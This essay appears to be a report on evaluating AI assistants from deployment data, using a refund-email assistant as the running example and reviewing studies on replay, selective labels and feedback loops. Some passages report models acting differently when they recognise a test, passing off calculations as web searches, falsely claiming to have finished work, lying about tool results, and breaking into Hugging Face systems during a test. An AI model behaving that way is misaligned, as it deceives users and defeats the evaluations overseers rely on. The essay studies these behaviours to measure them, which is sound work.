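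Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions. It also promises to measure the effect of individual lines by removing them. Changes that might make the agent less intelligent will go through more evaluations, a waiting period and a gradual release. More of its staff will use the same version as the public.

Anthropic is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on the faulty change with that access, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic doesn't mention adding a test for resumed sessions, which would be the obvious first addition to a regression suite.

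### Failures that nobody notices

A failure enters the corpus only if somebody notices it, so the corpus over-represents mistakes that are easy to see. Suppose 100 drafts a month contain the wrong amount and another 100 follow an expired policy. If staff catch 90 of the wrong amounts but only ten of the expired policies, the corpus will contain nine times as many wrong amounts, even though the two mistakes are equally common.

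The earlier 70% chance of noticing a failure has the same weakness, because it holds only if staff catch this mistake as often as they catch others. If they catch it only one time in ten, the chance that anyone notices it that month falls to 18%. A mistake that staff can't recognise will never enter the corpus through their rejections. The Good-Turing estimate won't reveal it either, because the sample contains only failures that people noticed.

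User complaints help only a little, because many errors give customers no reason to complain. Testing before release has an advantage here, because a tester can decide the right answer before seeing the assistant's draft. During deployment, the shop can get some of the same benefit by comparing refunds with policies suggested earlier.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures before they happen. They start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces an unwanted answer. Even if these probabilities are all tiny, they add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

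The method measures the elicitation probability of each query in a small test set and uses the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set. It assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of queries, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies that logarithm by the same factor.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing the unwanted answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases in the number of queries would reduce it to about 2.7 and then 1.8, so the riskiest query in 100,000 would have about a one-in-60 chance of producing the unwanted answer. The actual method fits a line to ten points, not two.

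Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on attempts to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimating the risk makes a system look safer than it is. Across their tests, the method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a log-normal distribution.

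A tenfold error is still large. If the shop's forecast of one failure in 10,000 drafts were off by that much, it could see ten failures a month or one every ten months. In the experiments, forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test set and depended on future queries resembling past ones. Many experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because checking every possible harmful answer would have taken much more computation.

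Angell and colleagues made the probabilities cheaper to measure. They altered a model's internal activity so that it produced harmful answers more often, sampled from this altered version, and corrected for the change:

estimated risk = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, while p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x under the original and altered models. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer is weighted by 1/1,000. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate risks of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

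The method requires access to the model's weights, which the shop wouldn't have if it used a commercial model through the internet. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates from 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But they split the requests at random, so many of the other 70% were probably similar to ones they had already measured, and a customer with an entirely new kind of problem would be a harder test.

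*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for estimating the probability of even rarer events, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in very small models. Some existing methods often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. Of the two strongest methods, the paper's new one was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The older one tended to overestimate, which made it the better choice when missing a danger was much worse than a false alarm.

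Having examples of a failure to diagnose is also more useful than knowing how often it happens. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of generating realistic examples of rare behaviour, using a billion responses from a small model to check the results. No method both used little compute and produced examples faithful to what the model would really produce. Simple methods such as changing the prompt stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs, while training on real examples needed about a million runs to match them.

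All of this work requires someone to define the behaviour first, while deployment can reveal a problem that nobody has named. Forecasting sycophancy might have helped OpenAI before the GPT-4o update, but only if someone had decided to measure it.

### Harms that must not happen once

Learning from deployment means allowing some failures to happen. If the shop's more careful staff catch each instance of a mistake with probability 60%, an average of about 0.7 wrong replies (0.4/0.6) go out before the first catch. If the less careful staff catch each instance with probability 20%, the average is four (0.8/0.2). At $120 per wrong reply, the expected losses before the first catch are $80 and $480. A shop can afford that, though more wrong replies may go out before the developer finishes a repair.

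The same approach is unacceptable if one failure could kill someone or expose their medical records, because adding the case to a corpus may protect the next person but doesn't help the person already harmed. Testing can also cause harm if it isn't properly contained. Xun and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

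Running many tests gives only limited reassurance about rare, catastrophic failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in ten million would take about 30 million conversations without the failure. Even then, a popular chatbot could produce it soon after release.

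For these harms, preventing the action is better than estimating how rarely the model will attempt it. Suppose the shop is worried that the assistant might reveal one customer's home address to another. The developer can make the order lookup return only orders belonging to the customer whose identity the shop has verified. The assistant then can't get another customer's address from the lookup, whatever the email asks for. Ordinary software tests can check this rule, although the Claude Code bug shows that software can pass its tests and still be wrong.

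Such a barrier works only against harms that someone has foreseen, and it may block legitimate requests, such as a question from a customer who ordered under an old account. If the developer records each blocked lookup, they can see which legitimate requests the rule prevents and can add the assistant's improper attempts to the failure corpus without having exposed anyone's address.

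## What the collected cases can and cannot measure

The shop now has a collection of approved drafts that serve as tests and a corpus of diagnosed failures. Dividing the number of failures by the number of drafts that staff reviewed can give a figure far from the assistant's true failure rate, because people seldom choose at random which drafts to check.

### Why reviewed cases are not a fair sample

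So far the shop's staff have read every draft. Once the assistant improves and most drafts are right, the shop could save money by having staff read only the risky ones. Suppose software flags a draft if it promises more than $100, concerns an order past its deadline or answers an angry customer. Staff will find many failures among the flagged drafts because these rules are meant to pick out drafts likely to fail. The kettle reply wouldn't be flagged, so it would go out unread and staff would miss any mistake in it.

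The shop could rely on customers' ratings instead, but few people leave them. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied a system that lets clinicians ask a language model questions from within a medical centre's electronic health records. Clinicians could rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but did so in only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Residents used the system often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more often. Unell and colleagues also say that the ratings may over-represent answers that provoked strong reactions. Clinicians rejected a third of the 878 rated answers kept for analysis, but their opinions of the unrated answers are unknown.

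Rejected work often has no known right answer either. The shop's staff write a new reply when they reject a draft, but a thumbs-down alone gives developers nothing to compare a later answer with. In an example from Unell and colleagues, a critical care physician asked for a patient's cardiology visits in date order and rejected the result without comment. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was a factual error, an omission or personal preference. Someone has to work out the right answer before a developer can test a new version on such a case. Developers will be tempted to keep the cases where that is easy, which would leave too few hard questions in the corpus.

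### Selective labels and verification bias

In machine learning, a *label* is the known result for a case, such as whether a draft was correct. Lakkaraju and colleagues named the problem of *selective labels* in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them, so the known outcomes come only from people whom a judge thought safe enough to release. The judge may also have noticed something missing from the file, so two defendants who look identical on paper may carry different risks.

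The coat record has the same gap. Its last row shows that the customer accepted store credit, but in response to the reply staff wrote. Nobody sent the draft, so it has no outcome. The shop learns how customers react only to drafts that staff approved, and what reviewers think only of drafts that somebody chose to review.

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial remedy called *contraction*, which uses differences between judges. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges. A computer program then picks which of them it would have jailed, until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. Because the remaining defendants were all released, the researchers know how many failed to return to court and can compare that number with the stricter judge's. The comparison is fair only if the judges handled similar cases. Contraction wouldn't help the shop with unread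 drafts, since no reviewer has looked at them.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that people want to improve. The shop's flags may therefore suit the old assistant's mistakes. A new version could make most of its mistakes in unflagged drafts, and the shop would then find fewer failures.

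A closely related problem in medicine, *verification bias*, arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis mainly in patients who have already tested positive. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes, who also devised a correction.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the correction with an invented cancer screening programme. Doctors scan 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan seems to detect 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

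But the 40 biopsies represent 400 people, so the five cancers imply about 50. The 75 biopsies represent 100 people, so the 50 cancers imply about 67. The scan therefore detects about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. The correction also raises the estimated share of healthy people the scan correctly clears from 58% to 91%. Someone who looked only at the biopsied patients would have wrongly concluded that the scan rarely misses a cancer and often raises false alarms.

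### Correcting the shop's failure rate

The same arithmetic works for refund emails. Suppose the software flags 500 of the month's 10,000 drafts. Staff review all 500 and find 200 failures. They also review 190 drafts picked at random from the other 9,500 and find four failures.

| | Drafts | Reviewed | Failures found | Drafts represented by each review | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
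| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 190 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 690 | 204 | | 400 |

The raw failure rate among reviewed drafts is 204/690, or about 30%. That is far too high, because the flagged drafts make up 72% of the reviews but only 5% of the month's work. To correct it, the shop weights each reviewed draft by one divided by its chance of review:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of yᵢ / πᵢ

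Here N is the number of drafts, yᵢ is 1 if reviewed draft i failed and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that staff would review it. For a flagged draft, πᵢ is 1, so each failure counts once. For an unflagged draft, πᵢ is 190/9,500, or 1/50, so each of the four failures found in that group counts as 50. The estimated total is 400 failures in 10,000 drafts, or 4%.

The correction also lowers the share of failures that the shop's flag appears to catch. Among reviewed drafts, that share is 200 of 204, or 98%. After the correction, it is 200 of 400, so half of the wrong drafts reach customers without anyone reading them.

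The formula requires every draft to have some chance of review. If the shop never sampled drafts that promise refunds under $50, their πᵢ would be zero and no weight could make up for the missing reviews. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this requirement rarely holds when human judgement decides which cases get labels, because people consistently pass over the cases that look easy. A random sample meets the requirement by design. The shop can still sample some drafts more heavily, say one in 20 of those that promise over $50 and one in 100 of the rest, as long as it records the probabilities.

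The shop also has to know why each draft was in the sample. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the estimated share of positive results that are correct is accurate only if doctors refer patients for confirmation purely on the basis of the test result, without using other information about the patient. Suppose a member of staff opens 20 unflagged drafts after hearing of a problem, finds ten failures and adds all 20 drafts to the random sample of 190. The failure rate among unflagged drafts would appear to rise from 2.1% to 6.7%, although the assistant hadn't changed. Extra checks like these are worth doing, but the shop should log them separately.

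Without any random reviews, the data barely narrow down the overall failure rate. The shop would know of 200 failures among the flagged drafts and nothing about the other 9,500, so the rate could be anywhere from 2%, if all the unflagged drafts were right, to 97%, if all were wrong. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only a range when the people who select cases see information that the records lack. A single estimate requires assuming, as above, that selection depends only on recorded information and that every kind of case has some chance of selection.

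Clinicians' ratings may not meet either assumption. Unell and colleagues can see that nurses rate more answers than residents do, and could weight the ratings to correct for that. But they don't know how annoyed a clinician has to be before clicking, so they can't calculate the chance that a particular answer would get a rating.

### How much four failures can show

Half of the 4% estimate comes from four drafts. If staff had found three failures in the random sample, the estimate would have been 3.5%, and with five it would have been 4.5%. Chance could easily produce larger differences. For four failures in 190 drafts, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.6% to 5.3%, or between 55 and 504 failures among the unflagged drafts. Adding the 200 flagged failures gives an overall rate between about 2.5% and 7%. The estimate of the share of failures the flag catches is even less precise, ranging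 from 28% to 78%.

The result would have been most misleading if the sample of unflagged drafts had contained no failures. By the rule of three, there could still have been about 150 failures among all the unflagged drafts, but the formula would have given a failure rate of 2% and implied that the flag catches every failure.

Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in medical studies. They simulated a screening test on 5,000 people and measured its accuracy as the chance that a random sick person gets a higher score than a random healthy one. A useless test scores 0.5 on this measure, a perfect one scores 1, and the simulated test's true value was 0.75. When the simulated doctors checked everyone for the disease, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.73 and 0.77. When they checked only 10%, mostly people with high scores, the estimates corrected for this selection ranged from 0.58 to 0.86.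 The corrected estimates were right on average, but only about as precise as those from a fully checked study of 100 people.

Published results can depend on a single patient. Cronin and Vickers cite a study reporting that a self-sampling test for the virus that causes cervical cancer detected 100% of cases after correction. The researchers had found no missed cases among the women they checked, but one missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

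The shop can narrow its interval by reviewing more unflagged drafts. With 760 randomly chosen drafts instead of 190, and the same failure rate, the interval would be roughly 3% to 5%. The calculation also assumes that staff judge the sampled drafts correctly. If they miss errors, the estimate will be too low.

### Comparing versions on selected cases

Selection also distorts comparisons between versions of the assistant. Suppose the assistant would repeat each of the 200 flagged failures only half the time. If the developer runs a new version on those 200 cases and 100 pass, the new version seems to have halved the failures, but the old version would also have passed about 100 on a second attempt.

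Rerunning both versions on the failure cases removes the effect of luck but not all of the bias. These cases still concentrate on the old version's weak spots, so an equally good version with different weak spots would look better. Approved cases have the opposite bias because they concentrate on what the old version did well.

Neither collection can show failures outside it. A new version could fix all 200 flagged failures but make 300 new mistakes on drafts that the old version got right. It would score perfectly on the failure corpus, yet its overall failure rate would rise from 4% to 5%.

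### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation study

Replay avoids this selection by running the new version on inputs drawn at random from recent use. In their June 2026 study, Williams and colleagues tested replay on ChatGPT and compared it with a kind of failure corpus.

To forecast a new model's behaviour, researchers took conversations with an existing model, picked users' messages at random and deleted everything after each one. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and GPT-5 Thinking graded them for 20 known kinds, such as harassment or lying about what a tool had returned. Once the new model was in use, GPT-5 Thinking graded real conversations for the same behaviours, so the researchers could check their forecasts.

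The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study excluded temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI staff, programming work in Codex and conversations with attached files. The sample is therefore representative of only part of ChatGPT's use, but the conversations were not selected because something had gone wrong in them.

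The failure corpus in the comparison was OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. It covers nine kinds of forbidden content, such as hate and self-harm. The comparison included three changes of model, so there were 27 cases in which to predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The table separates large changes in frequency from small ones.

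| Method | Direction right when the rate changed by at least 1.5 times | Direction right for smaller changes |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 12 of 13 | 8 of 14 |
| Challenging Prompts | 7 of 13 | 9 of 14 |

Replay did clearly better on the large changes, which matter most for release decisions. For small changes, neither method did much better than chance.

Three of the six large changes that the failure prompts missed concerned extremism. Every model had a measured failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts, so they could not show any change. In real use, extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 cases per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6. Once a system passes every case in a failure corpus, the corpus no longer provides information about trends, even if the system still fails on other inputs. However, the result of 12 against seven is less decisive than it sounds, because the two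 methods differed on only five of the 13 large changes, including the three about extremism.

Williams and colleagues also preregistered three hypotheses about their forecasts for GPT-5.4. The first was that replay would predict misbehaviour rates better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The results did not support it. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which made "no change" a hard forecast to beat. Replay was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

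The second hypothesis was that replay would predict the rates better than the failure prompts would. It did so in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the support is qualified because the researchers found and corrected an error after seeing the outcomes. The error had made the failure prompts look worse than they were, and the p-value before the correction was 0.006.

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about three of every 100,000 replies. An audit of real conversations found none, which is consistent with the hypothesis. The threshold is based on the assumption that the audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

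### The calculator hacking error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model passes off calculations as web searches. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11, so assuming no change would have been much more accurate than replay, which predicted a large fall when the rate had roughly tripled.

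To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. If the replay software worked exactly like ChatGPT, this would reproduce the rates seen in real use. Any difference must come from the software, not from changes in what users asked. The software caused most of the largest errors. With perfect software, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in how the two systems generated replies, which they say they have since fixed.

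The shop can run the same check by replaying last month's emails with the current version before it tests a new one, and comparing the failure rate with the 4% already measured. If the replay gives 1%, something in the test differs from the real system, and the shop should put little trust in the test's forecast for the new version.

The check can't reveal errors in the grading, because Williams and colleagues used the same graders to measure both the forecasts and the real rates. A grader that missed half of the lies about tools would miss them both before and after release, so the forecast would still appear accurate. The study shows how well replay predicts the rate of misbehaviour that the graders will find, which may not be the true rate.

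### Whether the model recognises a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked it to identify the evaluations. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for conventional tests of programming, mathematics and safety. The model seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`.

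A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how it was being overseen. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, but in 62% to 76% of the safety tests. They appeared in only 1.5% of a set of competition mathematics problems, although the model had classified nearly all of those records as tests. Recognizing a test seems to affect the model's reasoning most when the test concerns its conduct.

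Cases taken from real use probably look less like tests than invented cases do, because customers don't write their emails as test questions. A developer can lose this advantage by tidying the emails. The reduced and varied cases in a failure corpus each contain one plain sentence and one order, so they may look more like a test than the original emails do.

### Replaying work that uses tools

To replay a ChatGPT conversation, a model only has to write a new reply. Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the agent may search files or edit a database whose contents have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems is too risky.

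Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's programming agent. The simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only network services. The researchers then showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same work and asked which was real. The simulation passed for the real one 11.6% of the time without these extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that the judging model did no better than chance.

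That is a good result, but GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, and judging with a different model might reveal other flaws. The original run also becomes less useful when the new agent takes a different route. For the shop, a saved copy of the order system is simpler and more reliable than a simulated response.

### Using other people's conversations

An outside researcher, or an organization that has just started using an assistant, has no recent conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9%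 of the time.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) adds results for more models. WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, even though the conversations were too old to have been written with that fault in mind. But for six behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work, the errors in the estimates were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains little work of that kind.

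Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader decide whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average forecast error for such behaviours only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it made forecasts of how often models conceal uncertainty about three times worse.

A new shop could similarly start with refund emails from another retailer. It might get a rough idea of which mistakes are common, but it would learn little about mistakes that depend on its own policies. It should therefore replace the borrowed emails with its own as soon as it has enough.

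### Predicting what clinicians will reject

Unell and colleagues instead used their sparse ratings to predict rejections before the language model had answered. Their statistical model took in the question, the clinician's profession and department, and which of two language models would reply. They tested it on 19 weeks of later ratings and retrained it each week. It scored 0.719 (95% confidence interval 0.670 to 0.767) on the same scale Cronin and Vickers used, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

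The wording of the question contributed very little. A version given only the profession, department and language model scored 0.715, while one given only the question scored 0.618. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The groups didn't ask identical questions, but the physicians mentioned false information and missing clinical details in their comments, and the nurse practitioners may have needed only a summary.

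Predicting that a user will reject an answer is therefore different from predicting that the answer is wrong. If the medical centre moved the system from physicians to nurse practitioners, the rejection rate might fall even if the answers were no more accurate. A failure corpus built from these ratings should record who rejected each answer.

The predictions are also of limited use for deciding which answers to check. At a cautious setting, the model flagged 25 questions, and clinicians rejected the answers to 22 of them. It missed the other 146 rejections. At the most sensitive setting, it caught 167 of the 168 rejections, but only by flagging 415 of the 427 questions.

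At a middle setting, the predictor flagged 263 questions and caught 138 rejections, so its flags could help reviewers decide what to read first. The hospital would then have the same problem as the shop had with flagged drafts, and would need to review a random sample of unflagged answers to learn what the predictor misses.

### What each set is for

The shop needs three sets of cases, because they answer different questions.

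| Set | How cases enter it | What it can answer | What its score can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved cases | Staff accepted the reply and a second reviewer confirmed it | Can a new version still do work that the old one did well? | How often it fails in use |
| Failure corpus | Someone noticed a wrong draft and diagnosed it | Did a repair work, and has a known fault returned? | The overall failure rate, or faults that nobody has noticed |
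| Representative sample | Software draws drafts at random, with known probabilities | How often does the assistant fail, and which kinds of failure are common? | Rare failures and small changes |

Only the representative sample, of the three, gives a failure rate, but it detects small improvements slowly. The shop would need to grade about 5,300 random drafts from each version to distinguish a 4% failure rate from a 3% one, if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the difference. Running both versions on the same emails would usually require fewer drafts. The failure corpus can show much sooner whether the coat problem is back, because every run tests for it.

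A failure also affects the release decision differently depending on which set it comes from. One wrong draft in a random sample of 190 is unsurprising and gives little reason to delay a release. But if a new version again promises $120 under an expired policy, that single result may justify a delay, because the shop already knows what the mistake costs.

When staff find a failure in the random sample, the developer should diagnose it and copy it into the failure corpus. The original stays in the sample with its weight of 50. Cases from the corpus should never be added to the sample, because the estimated failure rate would then depend on how hard people had looked for failures.

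## How the suite gains and loses value over time

Each month of use adds cases to the shop's three sets. In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic claims that the value of evaluations "compounds over the lifecycle of an agent". OpenAI promised businesses "compounding advantages" and a dataset "that is hard to copy" in *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (November 2025). Neither company supports the claim with measurements, and both sell models to the businesses they advise.

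"Compounds" could mean three things. One is *accumulation*, in which 20 new tests a month make 240 in a year. Another is *reuse*, in which the shop checks every later change against all the tests it has collected. The third is *feedback*, in which better tests lead to a better assistant, which attracts more use and so supplies more cases. Only feedback works like compound interest, because it makes a bigger collection grow faster.

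### Reuse and feedback

Suppose the shop adds 20 tests each month and then makes one change to the assistant. The first change faces 20 tests, the second 40 and the twelfth 240. After n months, the number of checks the shop has run is:

20 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 10n(n + 1)

That is 1,560 checks after 12 months and 6,000 after 24. The number of checks nearly quadruples when the time doubles, even though the developer doesn't write tests any faster. Running all 6,000 checks ten times each would cost $1,800 at the three cents a run that Bhardwaj paid.

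A check is useful only if it catches something. If one check in 500 exposes a real regression, the suite catches about three in the first year and nine in the second. If the assistant doesn't change, the suite catches none, however large it is. Commey points out that suppliers sometimes update their models without notice, so the shop should still run the suite occasionally.

His prompt experiments show why old tests are worth rerunning. Additions to a prompt could improve one task while making another worse, and a developer who tested only the task they were improving would have missed the damage. A large suite is especially useful when changing models, because a new model can affect every task at once. Anthropic says teams with evaluations can move to a new model in days while others face weeks of testing, though it gives no figures.

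The feedback argument is weaker for the shop. Customers ask for refunds because their kettles arrive cracked, and better replies won't make them ask more often. A better assistant also produces fewer failures to learn from. If the share of wrong drafts fell from 10% to 1%, the shop would need ten times as many requests to collect the same number of failures. The argument is more plausible for a product that people can choose to use more, or for a supplier whose improved assistant wins new customers.

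OpenAI recommends what it calls a data flywheel, in which a business logs inputs, outputs and outcomes, and sends ambiguous or costly cases to experts. It then adds the experts' judgements to its tests and uses them to improve the system. None of these steps brings in more users, so the procedure is mainly a way to accumulate and reuse data.

### Why discovery slows

The supply of new failure modes also runs down. Suppose the assistant has 10 common modes that each affect one draft in 100, 50 occasional modes that each affect one in 5,000, and 500 rare modes that each affect one in 500,000. If a mode is expected to occur λ times a month, the chance that it first appears in month t is approximately:

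e^(−λ(t − 1)) × (1 − e^(−λ))

The first factor is the chance that the mode did not appear in any earlier month, and the second is the chance that it appears in this one. At 10,000 drafts a month, λ is 100 for a common mode, 2 for an occasional one and 0.02 for a rare one. For each kind, multiplying the product of the two factors by the number of modes gives the expected number of discoveries this month.

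| Kind of mode | Number of modes | New in month 1 | New in month 2 | New in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Occasional | 50 | 43 | 6 | 0 |
| Rare | 500 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 560 | 63 | 16 | 8 |

Failure modes found later also matter less, unless they are severe. Repairing the modes found in the first month would remove about 98% of all failures. The eight found in month twelve would together cause about one wrong draft every six months. Tests for these are worth writing if the mistake could expose a customer's address, but hardly worth it for a clumsy sentence.

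These figures apply only if someone notices every failure. If staff catch only 60% of them, the shop finds about 51 failure modes in the first month and five in the twelfth.

With 20,000 drafts a month, the shop would find about 251 failure modes in a year instead of 167, and all of the extra ones would be rare. This limits the benefit of more use, and so limits feedback even for a product that attracts more users.

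The calculation also assumes that the assistant and its work stay the same. A new model or a new returns policy can introduce common failure modes, and the shop then starts finding new modes faster again. The Good-Turing estimate should fall as the shop runs out of old modes to find and rise after such a change.

### NVIDIA's employee assistant

Few organisations have published measurements of such a loop. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes one for NVInfo, an assistant available to NVIDIA's more than 30,000 employees. About 800 people a week used it to ask about topics such as holidays, benefits and company policies. A language model called the router sent each question to one of seven specialised components. The system then reworded the question for searching, retrieved documents and wrote an answer.

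In the three months after release, employees gave 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings. The team looked for the causes of the negative ratings and trained smaller models to replace two parts of the system.

| Diagnosed cause | Negative ratings | Repair | Test result before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sent to the wrong component | 26 (5.25%) | Smaller router trained on employees' questions | 96% and 96% |
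| Question badly reworded | About 16 (3.2%), estimated from 250 ratings | Smaller model trained on synthetic questions | 73.8% and 77.5% |
| Other | 453 (91.5%) | None reported | None reported |

A question about vacation days in Canada, for example, had gone to the component that covered public holidays instead of the one that covered company policies. In another case, the system expanded "RESS" to "Resource" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services".

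The repairs covered less than a tenth of the complaints. The new router was no more accurate than the old one, but it was ten times smaller and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. Employees would barely have noticed the difference in speed, since a full answer took about 12 seconds. The lower computing costs may have been more useful.

The 96% score may be a weak measure of the router's quality. The team built its dataset from 729 original questions and 32 corrected ones. The 729 matches the number of thumbs-up ratings, so the old router's choices probably served as the right answers for those questions. If so, a router that repeated every old decision would score 729/761, or about 96%, without fixing any errors.

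The result for reworded questions is also hard to interpret. The team used a language model to generate 5,000 training and test questions from four example corrections and company web pages, so the new model, unlike the old one, had practised on questions much like the test questions. With about 500 test questions, the 3.7-point gain is also only about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent.

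Diagnosis took more human work than the word "flywheel" suggests. A language model flagged 140 questions as misrouted, but only 32 of them were. Shukla and colleagues report that the model detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, which is hard to reconcile with 108 false alarms out of 140 flags.

The original system averaged 4.2 out of 5 for correctness on the team's regression set of about 300 questions. The team didn't report a score on that set after the repairs or a later rate of negative ratings. The study shows that complaints can lead to repairs, and that a small trained model can replace a large one. It covers only one round of improvement, so it can't show whether later rounds become easier or more valuable.

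### Airbnb's Agent-in-the-Loop

Zhao and colleagues made a better comparison in Airbnb's pilot, testing the company's original customer support system against two retrained versions. One was trained on annotations made separately from live work, and the other on annotations that support staff made while helping customers.

| Measure | Original | Separate annotations | Live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
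| Share of relevant documents among the first 75 retrieved | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources a person cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Separate annotations alone produced between 41% and 70% of each improvement. Live annotations added the rest, but the test cases came from the same live process, which probably favoured the version trained on live annotations.

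Filtering may also explain part of the difference. A language model discarded 14.3% of the live examples before Airbnb trained the retrieval system, and 34.5% before it trained the model that writes replies. Without this filter, the version trained on live annotations scored 0.670 for finding documents and 0.112 for citations, the same as the version trained on separate annotations. A bigger collection therefore isn't necessarily better, and removing bad examples may have helped as much as collecting new ones.

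The 4.5% rise in adoption mentioned earlier is the loop-trained system's gain over the original, so it doesn't show what live annotation added to ordinary retraining. Zhao and colleagues' pilot also covered only English and was too short to show whether staff would tire of the work. Each person annotated about 11 cases a day. Each case had four steps, with median times of about one to two minutes a step, so the work took roughly an hour a day. Airbnb reports that these staff remained about as productive as colleagues who did no annotation.

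One result supports keeping old records. Retraining on both old and new annotations improved precision by 8% on old cases and 4% on recent ones, compared with retraining on new annotations alone.

Both companies mainly measured the value of feedback for training, so neither study shows that a test suite becomes more valuable with age. An experiment could test this directly by following similar teams through a year of changes, with half adding tests every month and the rest keeping a fixed suite. The researchers would count the regressions that reached users in each group.

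### When the right answer changes

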